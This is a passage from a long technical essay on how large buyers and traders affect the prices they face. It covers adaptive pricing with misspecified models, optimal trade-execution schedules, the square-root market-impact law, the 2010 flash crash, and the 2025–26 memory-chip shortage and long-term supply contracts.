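Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also describe a measure called performative power, the largest average change a firm can cause in other people's data by any action open to it. They compare a firm with none to a price taker, which can only do its best under current conditions. If the data are the prices suppliers charge, and all of them move together, a buyer's performative power is λ times the largest change it can make to its order. An investigator can find a lower bound on performative power by trying a single action and measuring the effect. One such calculation used a browser experiment and assumptions about web traffic, but no theory of why people click. It suggested that Google could influence about 30% of the visits to a rival shopping-comparison site.

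### Fitting a straight line to a curve

Real response curves aren't straight lines, and an optimizer doesn't know their shape in advance. Besbes and Zeevi (2012), in *On the (surprising) sufficiency of linear models for dynamic pricing*, studied the seller's version of this problem, in which a monopolist doesn't know its demand curve. The seller charges its current best guess for a while, then a slightly different price for equally long. It fits a straight line to the two sets of sales, calculates the price that would maximize revenue if demand followed that line, and repeats the process from that price.

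Prices set by repeatedly fitting a straight line to demand and maximizing revenue on that line provably converge to the best price, even when real demand isn't a straight line. Near the current price, the fitted line has about the same height and slope as the real demand curve, and the condition for maximum revenue depends only on those two numbers. So if the prices settle, the real curve must also meet that condition at the price where they settle.

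The proof assumes that the demand curve stays the same throughout, falls smoothly, and has a single revenue peak inside the permitted range of prices. It also assumes that random shocks to sales are independent and rarely extreme. Finally, the curve must not bend too sharply, which means that ½·D·|D″|/(D′)², where D is demand, has to stay below 1. Straight lines and exponential curves always satisfy this last condition, and S-shaped logit curves do so while fewer than three-quarters of customers buy.

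Over T periods, the seller loses at most C(log T)²√T compared with one that knew the demand curve, where C is a constant. Ignoring the logarithm, running for 100 times as many periods multiplies the total loss by about 10, so the average loss per period falls to about a tenth. Even a seller that knew demand was linear couldn't make the total loss grow more slowly than √T. In simulations with linear, exponential and logit demand, the seller earned between 80% and 97% of the best possible revenue over 1,000 periods, depending on the noise and the size of the price experiments. Over the first 100 periods, it earned as little as 69%.

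The method must estimate both the intercept and the slope of the price line. When Besbes and Zeevi fixed the intercept in advance and estimated only the slope, prices could settle at the wrong level or oscillate indefinitely. A re-quoting price taker has the same weakness, since it updates only the intercept and keeps the slope at zero. From two orders, one of 12 copies at 10 rupees each and one of 11 at 9.83, the library could work out the slope and go straight to ordering 6 copies.

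Their general theorem covers decisions other than pricing, but it assumes that the response falls as the decision variable rises, whereas a buyer's price rises with its order. The reasoning about where the process can settle still applies. With the library's benefit curve, orders that start close enough to the best one will converge to it if the slope of the response curve changes by less than b + 2λ over a range as wide as the order.

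### When conditions change between orders

A buyer of steel can rarely try two quantities under the same conditions, because energy prices, the season and other people's projects all change between orders. *Dynamic Learning and Pricing with Model Misspecification* (Nambiar, Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2019) shows how changing conditions can bias an estimate of the effect of price. In the paper, a seller observes some features of the market before setting each price. Demand is linear in price but not in the features, and the seller wrongly assumes that it is linear in both. Because the seller also uses the features to set the price, the price is correlated with the model's errors, and part of those errors ends up in the estimated effect of price.

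In one simulation of 5,000 periods, raising the price by one unit cut demand by 0.90. A seller that always charged the price that looked best ended up estimating this effect at 0.50, the lowest value the simulation allowed. Adding random price changes and refitting in the usual way also gave 0.50. Estimating the effect from only the random part of the price gave 0.91. So an optimizer that varies its orders at random also has to record the random part of each order and use it as the instrument.

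Nambiar and colleagues then looked at three years of sales from a chain of department stores. Ordinary fitting put the effect of price on sales close to zero in three groups of products and made it positive in the fourth, as if products sold better at higher prices. When they used average prices in other districts as an instrument, all four estimates became clearly negative, and those for the first three groups were 13 to 31 times as large. In simulations that used these data to model the stores' customers, the random-shock method earned 7–20% more than always charging the price that appeared best. This gain was not measured in a trial in the stores.

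Their guarantee is again that the loss grows with the square root of time, but only relative to the best seller that uses a straight-line model of the features. Relative to a seller that knows the true demand, the loss grows in proportion to time, because random shocks correct the slope but not errors in the rest of the model.

### How refitting can make things worse

Refitting a wrong model can do more damage than leaving it alone. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) analyses an airline that sells the same seats at a high and a low fare. The airline decides how many seats to hold back for high-fare passengers based on how many high-fare tickets it sold on earlier flights. But some passengers who would pay the high fare buy the low one when they can. If the airline releases more cheap seats, it therefore sells fewer expensive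 ones, lowers its estimate of high-fare demand, and releases still more cheap seats on the next flight.

An earlier version of the work, by Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), gives a numerical example. A plane has 100 seats, and the fares are 1 and 0.7. The airline expects 75 low-fare customers followed by 75 high-fare ones. In reality, 50 customers who will pay only the low fare arrive first, then 50 who will pay either, then 50 who buy only the high fare. The best policy is to hold back 95 seats for the high fare. If the airline never updated its wrong model, it would hold back 70. When it kept updating from its own sales, the number of seats held back fell over hundreds of flights to the worst possible value, even though the simulation started with all 100 held back.

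Avoiding forecasts doesn't necessarily prevent this. In *Revenue Management Without Forecasting or Optimization*, van Ryzin and McGill proved that an airline can reach the best levels by adjusting them directly, according to how often certain seat-filling events occur. Their proof relies on the standard conditions that determine which levels are best. The 2004 simulation also adjusted levels step by step, but with passengers who would switch fares, and it ended at the worst level.

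A purchasing system could spiral in a similar way if small orders cost more per unit. Suppose it cuts its orders for a component slightly, the supplier withdraws a volume discount, and the system records that the component has become more expensive. It then designs the component out of one product after another until it stops buying it. Someone reading the purchase record would think the supplier had kept raising its prices.

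### Signs that an operator could look for

Several of these faults leave traces in the records that an operator already keeps:

- Orders swing between large and small while the rest of the market is quiet. Besbes and Zeevi warn that a firm in this position may wrongly conclude that the market is unstable.
- The final price is above the forecast after large orders and below it after small ones.
- The estimated slope is near zero, has the wrong sign, or sits at the edge of the range that the software permits.
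- Two copies of the system with different starting values stay apart. In one of Besbes and Zeevi's examples the best price was 2. A seller that started at 4.5 and fitted its line to all past sales was typically still charging around 2.75 after 10,000 periods, at a cost of 5–6% of revenue. Using only recent sales removed the problem, though the prices then varied more.
- Estimates drift in one direction for months and results get worse as data accumulate.

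None of these signs appears when the system has settled at a stable but suboptimal point. To detect this, the operator has to keep varying some orders at random.

### What the methods need to know about people

An optimizer doesn't need to know anything about markets to use the coin-toss method. The method uses the optimizer's own orders, the coin tosses and the prices paid, and it would work the same way if the sellers were machines. The same is true of fitting a local straight line and of measuring performative power.

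Choosing instruments requires some knowledge of the market, because someone has to judge whether late permits also affect other buyers of steel. The optimizer's builders can make that judgement and give it a list of usable shocks, so it doesn't need to know why they are valid. The optimizer can also correct quotes by the average gap between past quotes and invoices, but to predict whether a supplier is padding a particular quote, it would need a counterparty model.

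In the spiral-down effect, the airline is mistaken about how passengers choose. A model of their choices would help, but the airline could find the best number of seats to hold back without one. If it varied that number at random and compared total revenue instead of high-fare sales, it would find that revenue peaks near 95, without learning that some passengers switch.

A crude model of people can also be worse than none. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review work that models the response to a decision by assuming everyone is perfectly rational and fully informed. Such models predict sudden jumps in behaviour that often don't occur. Their stable points also disappear if even a small fraction of people don't act strategically. Adding noise to the assumed behaviour makes the conclusions more robust.

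All these methods assume that the same order produces the same response whenever the optimizer places it, apart from random noise. This assumption fails if sellers notice the experiments and adapt to them, or if a supplier builds a new plant because of last year's orders.

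## Spreading a large trade over time in financial markets

Financial traders have used optimizers that allow for their own effect on the price since at least the 1990s, and they have much better data than steel buyers. An exchange records the time of every order to a fraction of a second, and a large fund may trade the same share thousands of times a year. When a fund wants to trade more than the market can absorb at once, it splits the whole order, called a metaorder, into many small child orders. An execution algorithm chooses the size and timing of the child orders, much as a design optimizer might choose when to order each batch of steel for a long building programme.

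### Why orders move prices

Buying a share doesn't change what the company earns, but it can raise the share's price because the buyer might know something. This is the classic explanation, from Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985). Kyle's model has an insider who knows what the share will turn out to be worth, noise traders who buy and sell at random, and competing market makers who take the other side of everyone's orders. The market makers see only the net order. If it is positive, the insider has probably been buying, so they raise the price to what the share is worth on average when the net order is that large.

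If values and orders follow normal distributions, the price is

p = p₀ + λ(x + u)

where x is the insider's order and u is the noise traders'. An insider who knows that the share is worth v expects to make (v − p₀ − λx)x, which is largest at x = (v − p₀)/(2λ). The 2 is there because each extra share also raises the price of all the others, as it did for the library. Competition leaves the market makers with no profit on average, and this fixes the slope:

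λ = S/(2U)

Here S is the standard deviation of the share's value, as the market makers see it, and U is the standard deviation of the noise traders' total order. The market is deep when there is a lot of random trading and little private information.

Suppose S is 2 dollars and U is 10,000 shares. Then λ is 0.0001, so an order for 10,000 shares moves the price by a dollar. An insider who knows that a 100-dollar share is worth 102 buys 10,000 of them at an average of 101 and makes 10,000 dollars. Someone with no information who buys 10,000 shares also raises the price by a dollar, because the market makers can't tell the two buyers apart.

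Kyle then lets the insider trade in many small steps. In the limit of continuous trading, the insider's expected profit is double that from a single auction, and the price reflects all the private information by the end. Kyle compares this insider to a monopsonist who moves up a residual supply curve and pays a different price at each point on it.

The insider needs to know the slope λ but nothing about individual market makers. The right λ depends on how heavily insiders trade on what they know. It is also the slope of a line fitted to predict the share's eventual value from the total order, so a market maker with a long enough record of both could estimate it without knowing that insiders exist.

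### Choosing a schedule

A fund that sells a large holding quickly pushes down the price it receives. If it sells slowly, the price may fall for other reasons while the fund still holds most of the shares. *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions* (Almgren and Chriss, 1999) works out the best compromise for a simple model of how trades move prices.

The model includes two kinds of price impact. Temporary impact is the discount needed to find buyers immediately, and it disappears once the selling stops. Permanent impact changes the price for the rest of the sale. In the linear version of the model, selling v shares a day requires a discount of hv dollars per share, and each share sold lowers all later prices by g dollars. Apart from these impacts, the price follows a random walk with a daily volatility of σ dollars.

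Selling X shares costs about gX²/2 in permanent impact, whatever the schedule, so only temporary impact and risk affect the choice. The fund minimizes

expected cost + r × variance of cost

where r measures its dislike of risk. If it has T days to sell, the number of shares it should still hold after t days is

x(t) = X × sinh(κ(T − t)) / sinh(κT), with κ = √(rσ²/h)

and sinh is the hyperbolic sine. When κ is close to zero, the fund sells the same amount every day. A larger κ moves the selling towards the start. Almgren and Chriss call 1/κ the half-life of the trade, although it is really the time in which the holding would shrink to about 37% if there were no deadline.

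Suppose a fund has five days to sell a million shares priced at 50 dollars, with a daily volatility of 1 dollar. Selling 200,000 shares a day lowers the price received by 10 cents, so h is 0.0000005. If the fund dislikes a standard deviation of a million dollars as much as a sure loss of 125,000 dollars, κ is 0.5 and the half-life is two days. The fund should then sell about 400,000 shares on the first day, followed by 248,000, 158,000, 108,000 and 86,000 on the remaining days.

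| Schedule | Cost of temporary impact | Standard deviation of total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts over five days | $100,000 | $1.29 million |
| Best schedule for a fund with a quarter of the risk aversion | $104,000 | $1.18 million |
| Best schedule for this fund | $135,000 | $0.97 million |
| Everything at a steady rate on the first day | $500,000 | $0.58 million |

If the whole sale also lowers the price permanently by 20 cents, that adds 100,000 dollars to the cost in every row. In the second row, the fund reduces the standard deviation by 9% but pays only 4% more, because equal daily sales minimize the cost and small departures from them raise it only slightly.

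The fund can fix this schedule before it starts. In a random walk, past price changes don't help predict future ones, so the fund has no reason to revise the plan halfway through. Almgren and Chriss explain impact by saying that other traders notice the selling and lower their bids, but the calculation uses only g and h.

A steel buyer could also save money by spreading purchases over time if mills raise their prices when their order books are full and lower them again once the orders have shipped. This wouldn't help with the part of the price increase that is permanent.

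Almgren and Chriss point out an odd consequence of treating price impact as linear in their model: a fund with a thousand shares should sell them on the same timescale as a fund with a million. They suggest using a different temporary impact function h for very large trades, because they expect a linear function to fit temporary impact worst.

### The square-root law

Measured impact isn't a straight line. On average, a metaorder moves the price by roughly

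impact = c × daily volatility × √(order size / daily volume)

where c is a number usually between 0.5 and 1. Take c = 1 and a share with a daily volatility of 2%. An order for 1% of the daily volume moves the price by 2% × √0.01, or 0.2%. An order for 10% moves it by 2% × √0.1, or 0.63%. On a 50-dollar share that is 10 cents and 32 cents.

During the trade, the price also rises with the square root of the amount bought so far, so a trader who buys at a steady rate pays an average of two-thirds of the final increase. The order for 10% of daily volume therefore costs about 32 times as much in impact as the order for 1%. If impact were proportional to order size, it would cost 100 times as much.

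Extending a straight line from orders of 1% would predict an impact of 2% for the larger order, over three times too high. A slope taken from the larger orders would underestimate the impact of small ones by a factor of three.

Under the square-root law, impact also doesn't depend on how long the order takes. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026) write in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* that two orders of the same size have essentially the same impact even if one makes up 0.1% of trading while it lasts and the other 1%. In the Almgren–Chriss example, selling in one day instead of five multiplied the cost of temporary impact by five. If the square-root law is right, trading slowly saves much less than that, at least for orders that remain a small part of the market.

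Like the construction firms in the earlier example, funds that rent the same software can underestimate their joint impact. If a hundred copies each buy 0.1% of a share's daily volume on the same afternoon, each forecasts that its order will raise the price by 0.06%. But if the market responds as it would to a single order for 10% of daily volume, the price rises by 0.63%.

### Evidence from individual traders

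The largest test, *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024), uses data on every order on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019, including codes for the accounts that sent them. Sato and Kanazawa counted each run of only buys or only sells by the same trader as one metaorder. For each liquid stock, they then modeled price changes as a power of order size and estimated the exponent that fit best.

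Over 2,299 fits, the power averaged 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071. (A stock could count twice because the exchange changed its system in 2015.) When Sato and Kanazawa simulated data with a true power of exactly a half, the fits again averaged 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.062, so most of the variation between stocks is probably measurement error. For 1,293 individual traders, the power averaged 0.493. Across stocks, the power showed no relationship to the way large orders are distributed or split, contrary to the predictions of two well-known theories.

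The constant c is less settled, averaging 0.84 across stocks and 1.50 across traders. An error in c directly affects the forecast cost, so a fund would still want to estimate its own value of c.

### Scrambling the traders' identities

In *The "double" square-root law*, Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025) used records from the same exchange to check whether it matters who is trading. They kept each order's time, size and direction but shuffled the traders' identity codes among the orders, then regrouped the orders into metaorders by the new codes. An artificial metaorder might combine purchases by a pension fund, a bank and a day trader who had no common plan.

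The artificial metaorders followed the same square-root curve as the real ones, with the same c. Maitrier and colleagues conclude that impact is essentially mechanical and doesn't depend on the information behind a trade. They mention an unpublished experiment from 2010 in which completely random orders had a similar average impact to other orders. That experiment is close to the coin-toss method of the previous section and is stronger evidence of cause and effect than any regrouping of old trades.

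The square-root law can be measured even without traders' real identities. Maitrier, Loeper and Bouchaud (2025), in *Generating realistic metaorders from public data*, took public records, which don't identify traders, and assigned each trade at random to one of a few invented traders. With futures on the EuroStoxx share index from 2016 to 2018, this produced about three million metaorders and a square-root curve over a ten-thousandfold range of sizes. With a suitable number of invented traders, c was about 0.5, and it was also about 0.5 for seven Paris stocks. When the researchers flipped the direction of trades at random, the impact vanished, so the method alone doesn't create it.

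Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, used 178 days of anonymous Nasdaq records for Apple shares and treated stretches of mostly one-sided trading as metaorders. The first 20 days gave 1,012 metaorders, with c = 0.69 and a fitted power of 0.50 (95% interval 0.32 to 0.66). When Vasaikar scrambled the order of events, none of 80 attempts gave a usable fit. So the order of buying and selling matters, even though the names attached to the trades don't seem to.

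Vasaikar also gives a corrected value of 0.34 for c, because a one-sided stretch usually mixes several traders' orders and so overstates what one trader did. Artificial metaorders have a similar problem. When an invented trader makes five purchases in a row, real traders have often been buying in between, and their trades move the price too. The scrambling results describe how prices move along with a stream of orders, which isn't enough by itself to show what one additional order would do.

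Even so, a trader on an anonymous exchange can forecast its average impact from the order size, the daily volume, the volatility and c, without information about any particular counterparty. This is probably the best evidence from any market that a response curve can be enough.

But the exchange hides the traders' names from each other, so other traders can't respond to them directly. A steel mill, by contrast, knows who is ordering, and may also know what the buyer is building and when it has to be finished. Even on an exchange, traders who learn that someone has to sell a large position can take advantage of it. There may be a hint of this in the Tokyo data, where impact stops following the curve after about 50 child orders. Maitrier and colleagues suggest that other traders may have detected these very large orders and taken the other side, although there are other possible explanations.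 The shuffled metaorders were generally smaller than real ones, so they provide less evidence about orders of that size.

The curve also averages over traders who behave quite differently. Maitrier and colleagues followed the traders whose standing offers were filled, and found that some moved their next offer well away from the last price while others kept competing for business. According to an earlier measurement that Bouchaud and colleagues cite, average impact is only about a third as large as the random price movement around it, so the curve is a poor guide to any single trade. If the random movement is normally distributed, the price rises in only about 63% of large purchases.

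### Why a square root?

Researchers still disagree about why price impact grows roughly with the square root of a trade's size, and the answer affects how far an optimizer can trust a curve fitted to its past trades.

*Diffusive in plain sight* (Bonart, 2026) starts from the fact that past price changes are almost useless for predicting future ones. Bonart assumes that this would still be true if one trader had stayed out of the market. That trader's impact is the difference between the price with and without the trader. If the trader has no information about future prices, the steps of that impact must therefore be uncorrelated too. The variances of uncorrelated steps add up, so after n trades the variance of the impact is proportional to n and its typical size to √n.

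In this account, arbitrage makes the steps uncorrelated. If a fund's habit of buying all afternoon makes the price rise predictably, other traders will buy earlier and remove the pattern. The response curve then depends partly on the fund's own habits. Bonart warns that a law fitted to a fund's history may become useless if the fund changes its style or puts in much more money. Execution optimizers usually don't account for this possibility, because they compare schedules under a fixed impact law.

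Bouchaud and colleagues, of the investment firm Capital Fund Management, replied in October 2026 that Bonart's argument gives how widely impact varies, whereas the square-root law describes its average. For the average to follow a square root, each trade has to matter less the longer the metaorder has been running. Traders would somehow have to know when the metaorder began, and on Bonart's account they would have to sort anonymous trades by sender. Bouchaud and colleagues estimate that a metaorder making up 10% of trading might become statistically detectable after about 100 trades in good conditions, while one making up 1% could take a million trades in bad conditions.

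They prefer an explanation based on volume. Suppose that M equal metaorders make up a day's trading, so each is 1/M of the volume, and that impact is c × σ × (1/M)^δ. If the metaorders are independent, their combined variance is

M × c²σ² × M^(−2δ) = c²σ² × M^(1 − 2δ)

If metaorders cause a fixed share of the day's price variance, c can be the same for every M only when δ is 1/2. Bouchaud and colleagues say they still lack a detailed explanation of why the share should be fixed.

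*Diffusive Market Impact* (Bonart, 2026) describes how the market could adapt to a trader without identifying that trader. Many arbitrageurs each see past price changes and a small piece of private information, and each removes whatever pattern that information reveals. Together they remove all the patterns, although none of them could reconstruct the trader's strategy. The proof makes the strong assumption that the arbitrageurs collectively know everything about how the price would have moved without the trader.

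Data could help settle this. Bouchaud and colleagues argue that, on one reading of Bonart's theory, a metaorder that comes long after a trader's previous one shouldn't follow the square-root law. Their firm's data seem to contradict this prediction, but they are rechecking the data. Bonart would like to see a test on a trader whose pattern of orders is very different from the rest of the market's, but knows of none so far. On either theory, a trader can forecast average impact without modelling individuals, but if Bonart is right, it must re-estimate the impact curve after every lasting change in how it trades.

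### Replayed data and simulated markets

The easiest way to test an execution algorithm is to replay recorded prices to it one at a time and calculate what its trades would have earned. The recorded prices stay the same whatever the algorithm does, so the test treats it as a price taker. A more careful replay uses the recorded list of offers at each price and charges a large order more as it uses up the cheapest offers. But the next list is also a recording, so it doesn't reflect the purchase.

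Suppose a strategy makes 0.4% on each purchase and later resale in a replay. With c = 0.5 and a daily volatility of 2%, a trader using 1% of the daily volume loses about 0.13% to impact over the two trades and keeps 0.27%. A trader using 10% loses 0.42%, which is more than the profit. The replay shows the same 0.4% profit in both cases. The tester can subtract an estimate of impact calculated from a formula, but the accuracy of the result then depends on the accuracy of the formula.

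In an interactive simulator, the algorithm's orders change what happens next. Some simulators contain software traders with rules for when to buy, sell or withdraw. Others use a statistical model fitted to market data to generate the next orders and prices from recent prices and orders, including the algorithm's own.

Models of this kind can wrongly predict how prices respond to a large trade. In *Why is the estimation of metaorder impact with public market data so challenging?* (2025), Naviglio, Bormetti and colleagues fitted a linear model and a neural network to a month of Nasdaq trading in Microsoft and Amazon, then calculated what each model predicted for a large purchase. The predicted price rose in almost a straight line and hardly fell back afterwards. During real metaorders, the rise slows as the buying continues, and the price partly falls back when the buying ends.

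Naviglio and colleagues think the models misrepresent why purchases come in runs. In the data, purchases tend to follow one another mostly because the same trader is still working through a metaorder. A fitted model treats the first purchase as the cause of the rest, so when a tester adds a purchase, the model generates follow-on purchases that nobody would really make, and these push the price up further. The predictions became more realistic when the researchers let only a fraction of the added trading trigger other orders.

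Simulator builders can check for this problem by running metaorders for 1% and 10% of daily volume. The larger order should have about three times the impact, and the price should partly recover afterwards. Passing this test wouldn't show that the simulated traders resemble real people, since the scrambling results suggest that very different groups of traders can produce the same curve.

### Agents that learn to execute trades

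Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, rewarding it for good results. An execution agent gets a higher reward for buying at lower prices or selling at higher prices. How much it can learn about its own effect on prices depends on its training environment.

*Reinforcement Learning for Optimized Trade Execution* (Nevmyvaka, Feng and Kearns, 2006) trained agents on replayed Nasdaq order books. An agent paid more when it used up the recorded offers, but other traders never reacted, so it could not learn about lasting impact. If the training market instead applies the Almgren–Chriss equations, the builders have already supplied the impact model. The agent can at best rediscover the schedule given above, which makes this a useful check on the training method.

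Cheridito and Weiss (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market Impact*, trained agents in an interactive market with noise traders, tactical traders who responded to imbalances between buy and sell orders, and in some versions a strategic trader with a large position of its own to buy or sell. Without a formula for price impact, the agents learned from experience how to divide their orders between immediate trades and offers at chosen prices. They outperformed standard strategies in these markets.

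An agent trained this way has learned how to act, but it may or may not contain anything like a response curve. The simulated traders are simple counterparty models that the builders wrote into the environment. An agent could learn to exploit these traders' rules without being told about them, and it would probably do worse in a market where people followed different rules.

### The flash crash of May 2010

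On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. That September, staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. Their account centres on an execution program that didn't allow for its own effect on prices.

At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, without regard to price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. When the group had earlier made a sale of similar size that also took price and time into account, the first 75,000 contracts took over five hours.

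High-frequency traders, who use computers to buy and resell within seconds, bought many of the first contracts and soon began selling them to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. This trading pushed up the volume, which made the program sell faster.

A simple calculation shows how such a rule can run away. Suppose that other people trade B contracts a minute, and that intermediaries resell each contract from the program k times within the minute. Then

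next minute's sales = 0.09 × (B + (1 + k) × this minute's sales)

With no reselling, the program's sales settle at about 10% of B. If k is 5, they settle at about 20%. If k is above roughly 10, they grow every minute until the program runs out of contracts. Much of the volume here came from traders reselling the same contracts, so it was a less reliable sign than usual that there were plenty of buyers.

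The E-mini fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 the exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading for five seconds, and when trading resumed the price steadied and began to recover. The disruption had meanwhile spread to individual shares, where more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of moments earlier.

The crash had other causes besides the program. Traders were already nervous about Greek government debt, and other investors were selling too. CME Group, which runs the exchange, objected that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of that day's volume. In 2016 a British trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to fraud and to spoofing, which means placing orders intending to cancel them. US prosecutors said his trading had contributed to the crash.

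For an order of 1.3% of daily volume, the square-root law predicts an impact of about a ninth of the daily volatility, even with c = 1. If the volatility is 1.5%, the impact is less than 0.2%. A fund that relied on the law would have had no warning of a 5% fall, because the law describes the average order in a market where other people are still willing to trade. A minimum price, below which the program would stop and wait for a person to decide, could have kept it from selling into the collapse without a model of high-frequency traders.

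## Buying materials and components when few sellers can supply them

A design optimizer that buys memory chips or turbine blades may have only three possible suppliers, whereas an execution algorithm on an exchange can nearly always find someone to trade with. Those suppliers may need years to add capacity, and they negotiate with the buyer over delivery dates, deposits and the terms for changing or cancelling an order, as well as the price. A response curve can describe some of this, but no such curve exists for parts of the market.

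### Discounts that hide rising costs

Large orders often cost less per unit even when they are making the material scarcer. Suppose a steel mill spends 10,000 dollars setting up its rolling line for each order, and every tonne the buyer takes raises the price of all its tonnes by a fifth of a cent. If the buyer places a single order for q tonnes, it pays

price per tonne = 500 + 10,000/q + 0.002q

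The price of steel per tonne falls as orders grow to about 2,200 tonnes, then rises. It is about 600 dollars a tonne for an order of 100 tonnes, 512 for 1,000, 521 for 10,000 and 700 for 100,000. A buyer that had never ordered more than 1,000 tonnes would wrongly conclude that steel gets cheaper the more it buys.

The discount also changes the usual relation between price and marginal outlay. The setup cost is the same for any order, so an extra tonne adds 500 + 0.004q dollars to the bill. That is 504 dollars at 1,000 tonnes, which is below the price, and 540 dollars at 10,000 tonnes, which is above it. A system that compares the value of one more tonne with its price will therefore buy too little in the first case and too much in the second.

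The optimizer can separate the two effects by splitting the same total into orders of different sizes. Ten orders of 1,000 tonnes cost 530 dollars a tonne, against 521 for one order of 10,000, and the difference comes entirely from the setup cost. The optimizer still needs only a response curve, but the curve must have two inputs, the size of each order and the total bought.

### How economists measure buyer power

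Much of the evidence on buyer power comes from labour markets. In *Monopsony in the US Labor Market*, Yeh, Macaluso and Hershbein (2022) used administrative data on US manufacturing plants to estimate each plant's markdown, which is the revenue that one more worker brings in divided by the wage. The average was 1.53, so a worker earned about 65 cents of each extra dollar of revenue they brought in. If employers' power over wages explains the whole gap, the markdown equals 1 + 1/ε, by the rule for marginal outlay given earlier, where ε is the elasticity of labour supply to the plant. A markdown of 1.53 then implies an elasticity of only about 1.9.

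Company accounts don't show what one more worker would bring in, so economists have to infer it. The usual method estimates how much output rises when a plant uses 1% more of an input (θ) and compares this with the input's share of revenue (α). For labour, θ/α combines the plant's power over wages with its power over the price of its own products. To remove the second part, the analyst divides by the same ratio for another input, usually materials:

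markdown = (θ/α for labour) / (θ/α for materials)

If 1% more labour raises output by 0.3% and wages take 20% of revenue, the ratio for labour is 1.5. If 1% more materials raises output by 0.6% and materials take 50% of revenue, the ratio for materials is 1.2. Dividing the labour ratio by the materials ratio gives a markdown of 1.25.

This calculation assumes that the analyst has the right production function and that the plant minimizes its costs and can freely adjust both inputs. It also assumes that the plant is a price taker for materials, which is a problem when studying large buyers of materials. If a plant's true markdown were 1.53 for labour and 1.2 for materials, the method would give 1.28 for labour and no markdown for materials. Interpreting the result as a supply elasticity also assumes that workers don't bargain. If they do, the gap between wages and the revenue from extra labour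 also depends on how much of the firm's profit they can capture.

Yeh and colleagues describe their paper as agnostic about where employers' power comes from. Estimates of how that power has changed differ. Yeh and colleagues found that the aggregate markdown fell between the late 1970s and the early 2000s and has risen sharply since. Traina (2022), in *Labor Market Power and Technological Change in U.S. Manufacturing*, also used plant-level census data, but found that production workers received the full value of their extra output in 1972 and only half of it by 2014. Many manufacturers seem to have considerable buying power, but its estimated size depends a lot on the method.

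A factory hiring from thousands of workers can use its power over wages knowing only a response curve, like the monopsonist in the first section. The memory chip market is an example of large buyers facing very few sellers.

### The memory-chip shortage of 2025 and 2026

Computers use DRAM chips for the data they are working on and NAND flash chips for stored files. AI accelerators need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is DRAM stacked in layers. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung had 38% of DRAM revenue, SK hynix 29% and Micron 21%, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026).

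The shortage began in the first half of 2025, when makers discontinued older types of DRAM, and then spread to all general-purpose DRAM, according to Counterpoint Research's *Micron Achieves Record Performance Amid Surging Memory Prices*. Makers were also moving capacity to chips for AI. By October 2025, analysts were warning that this shift had squeezed the supply of ordinary chips, according to The Star's *Nvidia supplier SK Hynix offers bullish outlook after record quarterly profit* (2025).

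The main buyers were cloud companies building data centres. In February 2026, Evertiq (2026) reported that, according to the research firm TrendForce, these companies were accepting higher prices to secure supply, and other buyers would probably follow to keep their share of the output. Makers of phones and PCs were much less able to pay higher prices. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that their shipments fell by about 20%.

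Even specialists underestimated the price rises. In December 2025, Counterpoint analyst Hwang (2025) expected an increase of 15–20% in the first quarter of 2026. Counterpoint later put the actual increase at 80–90%, according to GamesBeat's *Memory chip prices soar up to 90% in Q1 2026* (2026). The table combines several measures, so it gives only a rough picture.

| Period | Price rise on the previous quarter | What the figure covers |
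|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 40–60% | DRAM |
| January–March 2026 | 80–90% | DRAM, NAND and HBM |
| March–May 2026 | Just over 60% | Micron's DRAM |
| July–September 2026 | About 20% | DRAM revenue divided by shipments |

The last figure follows from a 24.5% rise in revenue, reported in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026), and a rise of about 4% in shipments. Compounding the rows gives roughly a fivefold price increase in a year. TechRadar reports a similar increase for one common product, a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, whose contract price rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026.

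Higher prices brought little extra supply because new factories take so long to build. In its June 2026 earnings call, *MU Q3 2026 Earnings*, Micron blamed long construction times, a shortage of skilled workers, permits and the need for more electricity. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) also takes more manufacturing capacity per bit than ordinary memory, so making more of it leaves less capacity for other memory.

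Sellers therefore rationed their output. In August, 鲍 relayed industry estimates that buyers were typically getting 60–70% of the quantity they had aimed for (*报道：存储三大原厂“2027年产能已提前售罄”，应验“明年是存储最短缺年份*). The three big DRAM makers had already allocated all their 2027 output. Some buyers didn't know that July and August were the crucial months for asking, and those who did kept quiet to avoid sharing the supply with more buyers.

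### How contracts came to cover so much of the output

Memory makers' earlier "long-term agreements" lasted twelve months and weren't binding, according to *마이크론 회장이 밝힌 '메모리 장기공급계약'의 비밀* (박, 2026). Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, called the name a misnomer. By June 2026 Micron had signed 16 take-or-pay contracts, under which customers pay for the agreed volume even if they don't take it. Most run to the end of 2030. In the largest contracts, the price of existing products can't rise above its level in the second quarter of 2026 or fall below a floor at which Micron's profit margins would exceed those of its best quarter in any earlier cycle. Customers committed 22 billion dollars in deposits and other guarantees, 18 billion of it in cash.

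Samsung's contracts also run for five years, but it renews them annually so that about five years always remain. 박 (2026) reports in *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법* that Samsung had signed with five large data-centre companies by August. People in the industry believed these to be Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle. By the end of October, Samsung had ten such customers and SK hynix had fourteen. Carmakers and phone makers were also asking for contracts.

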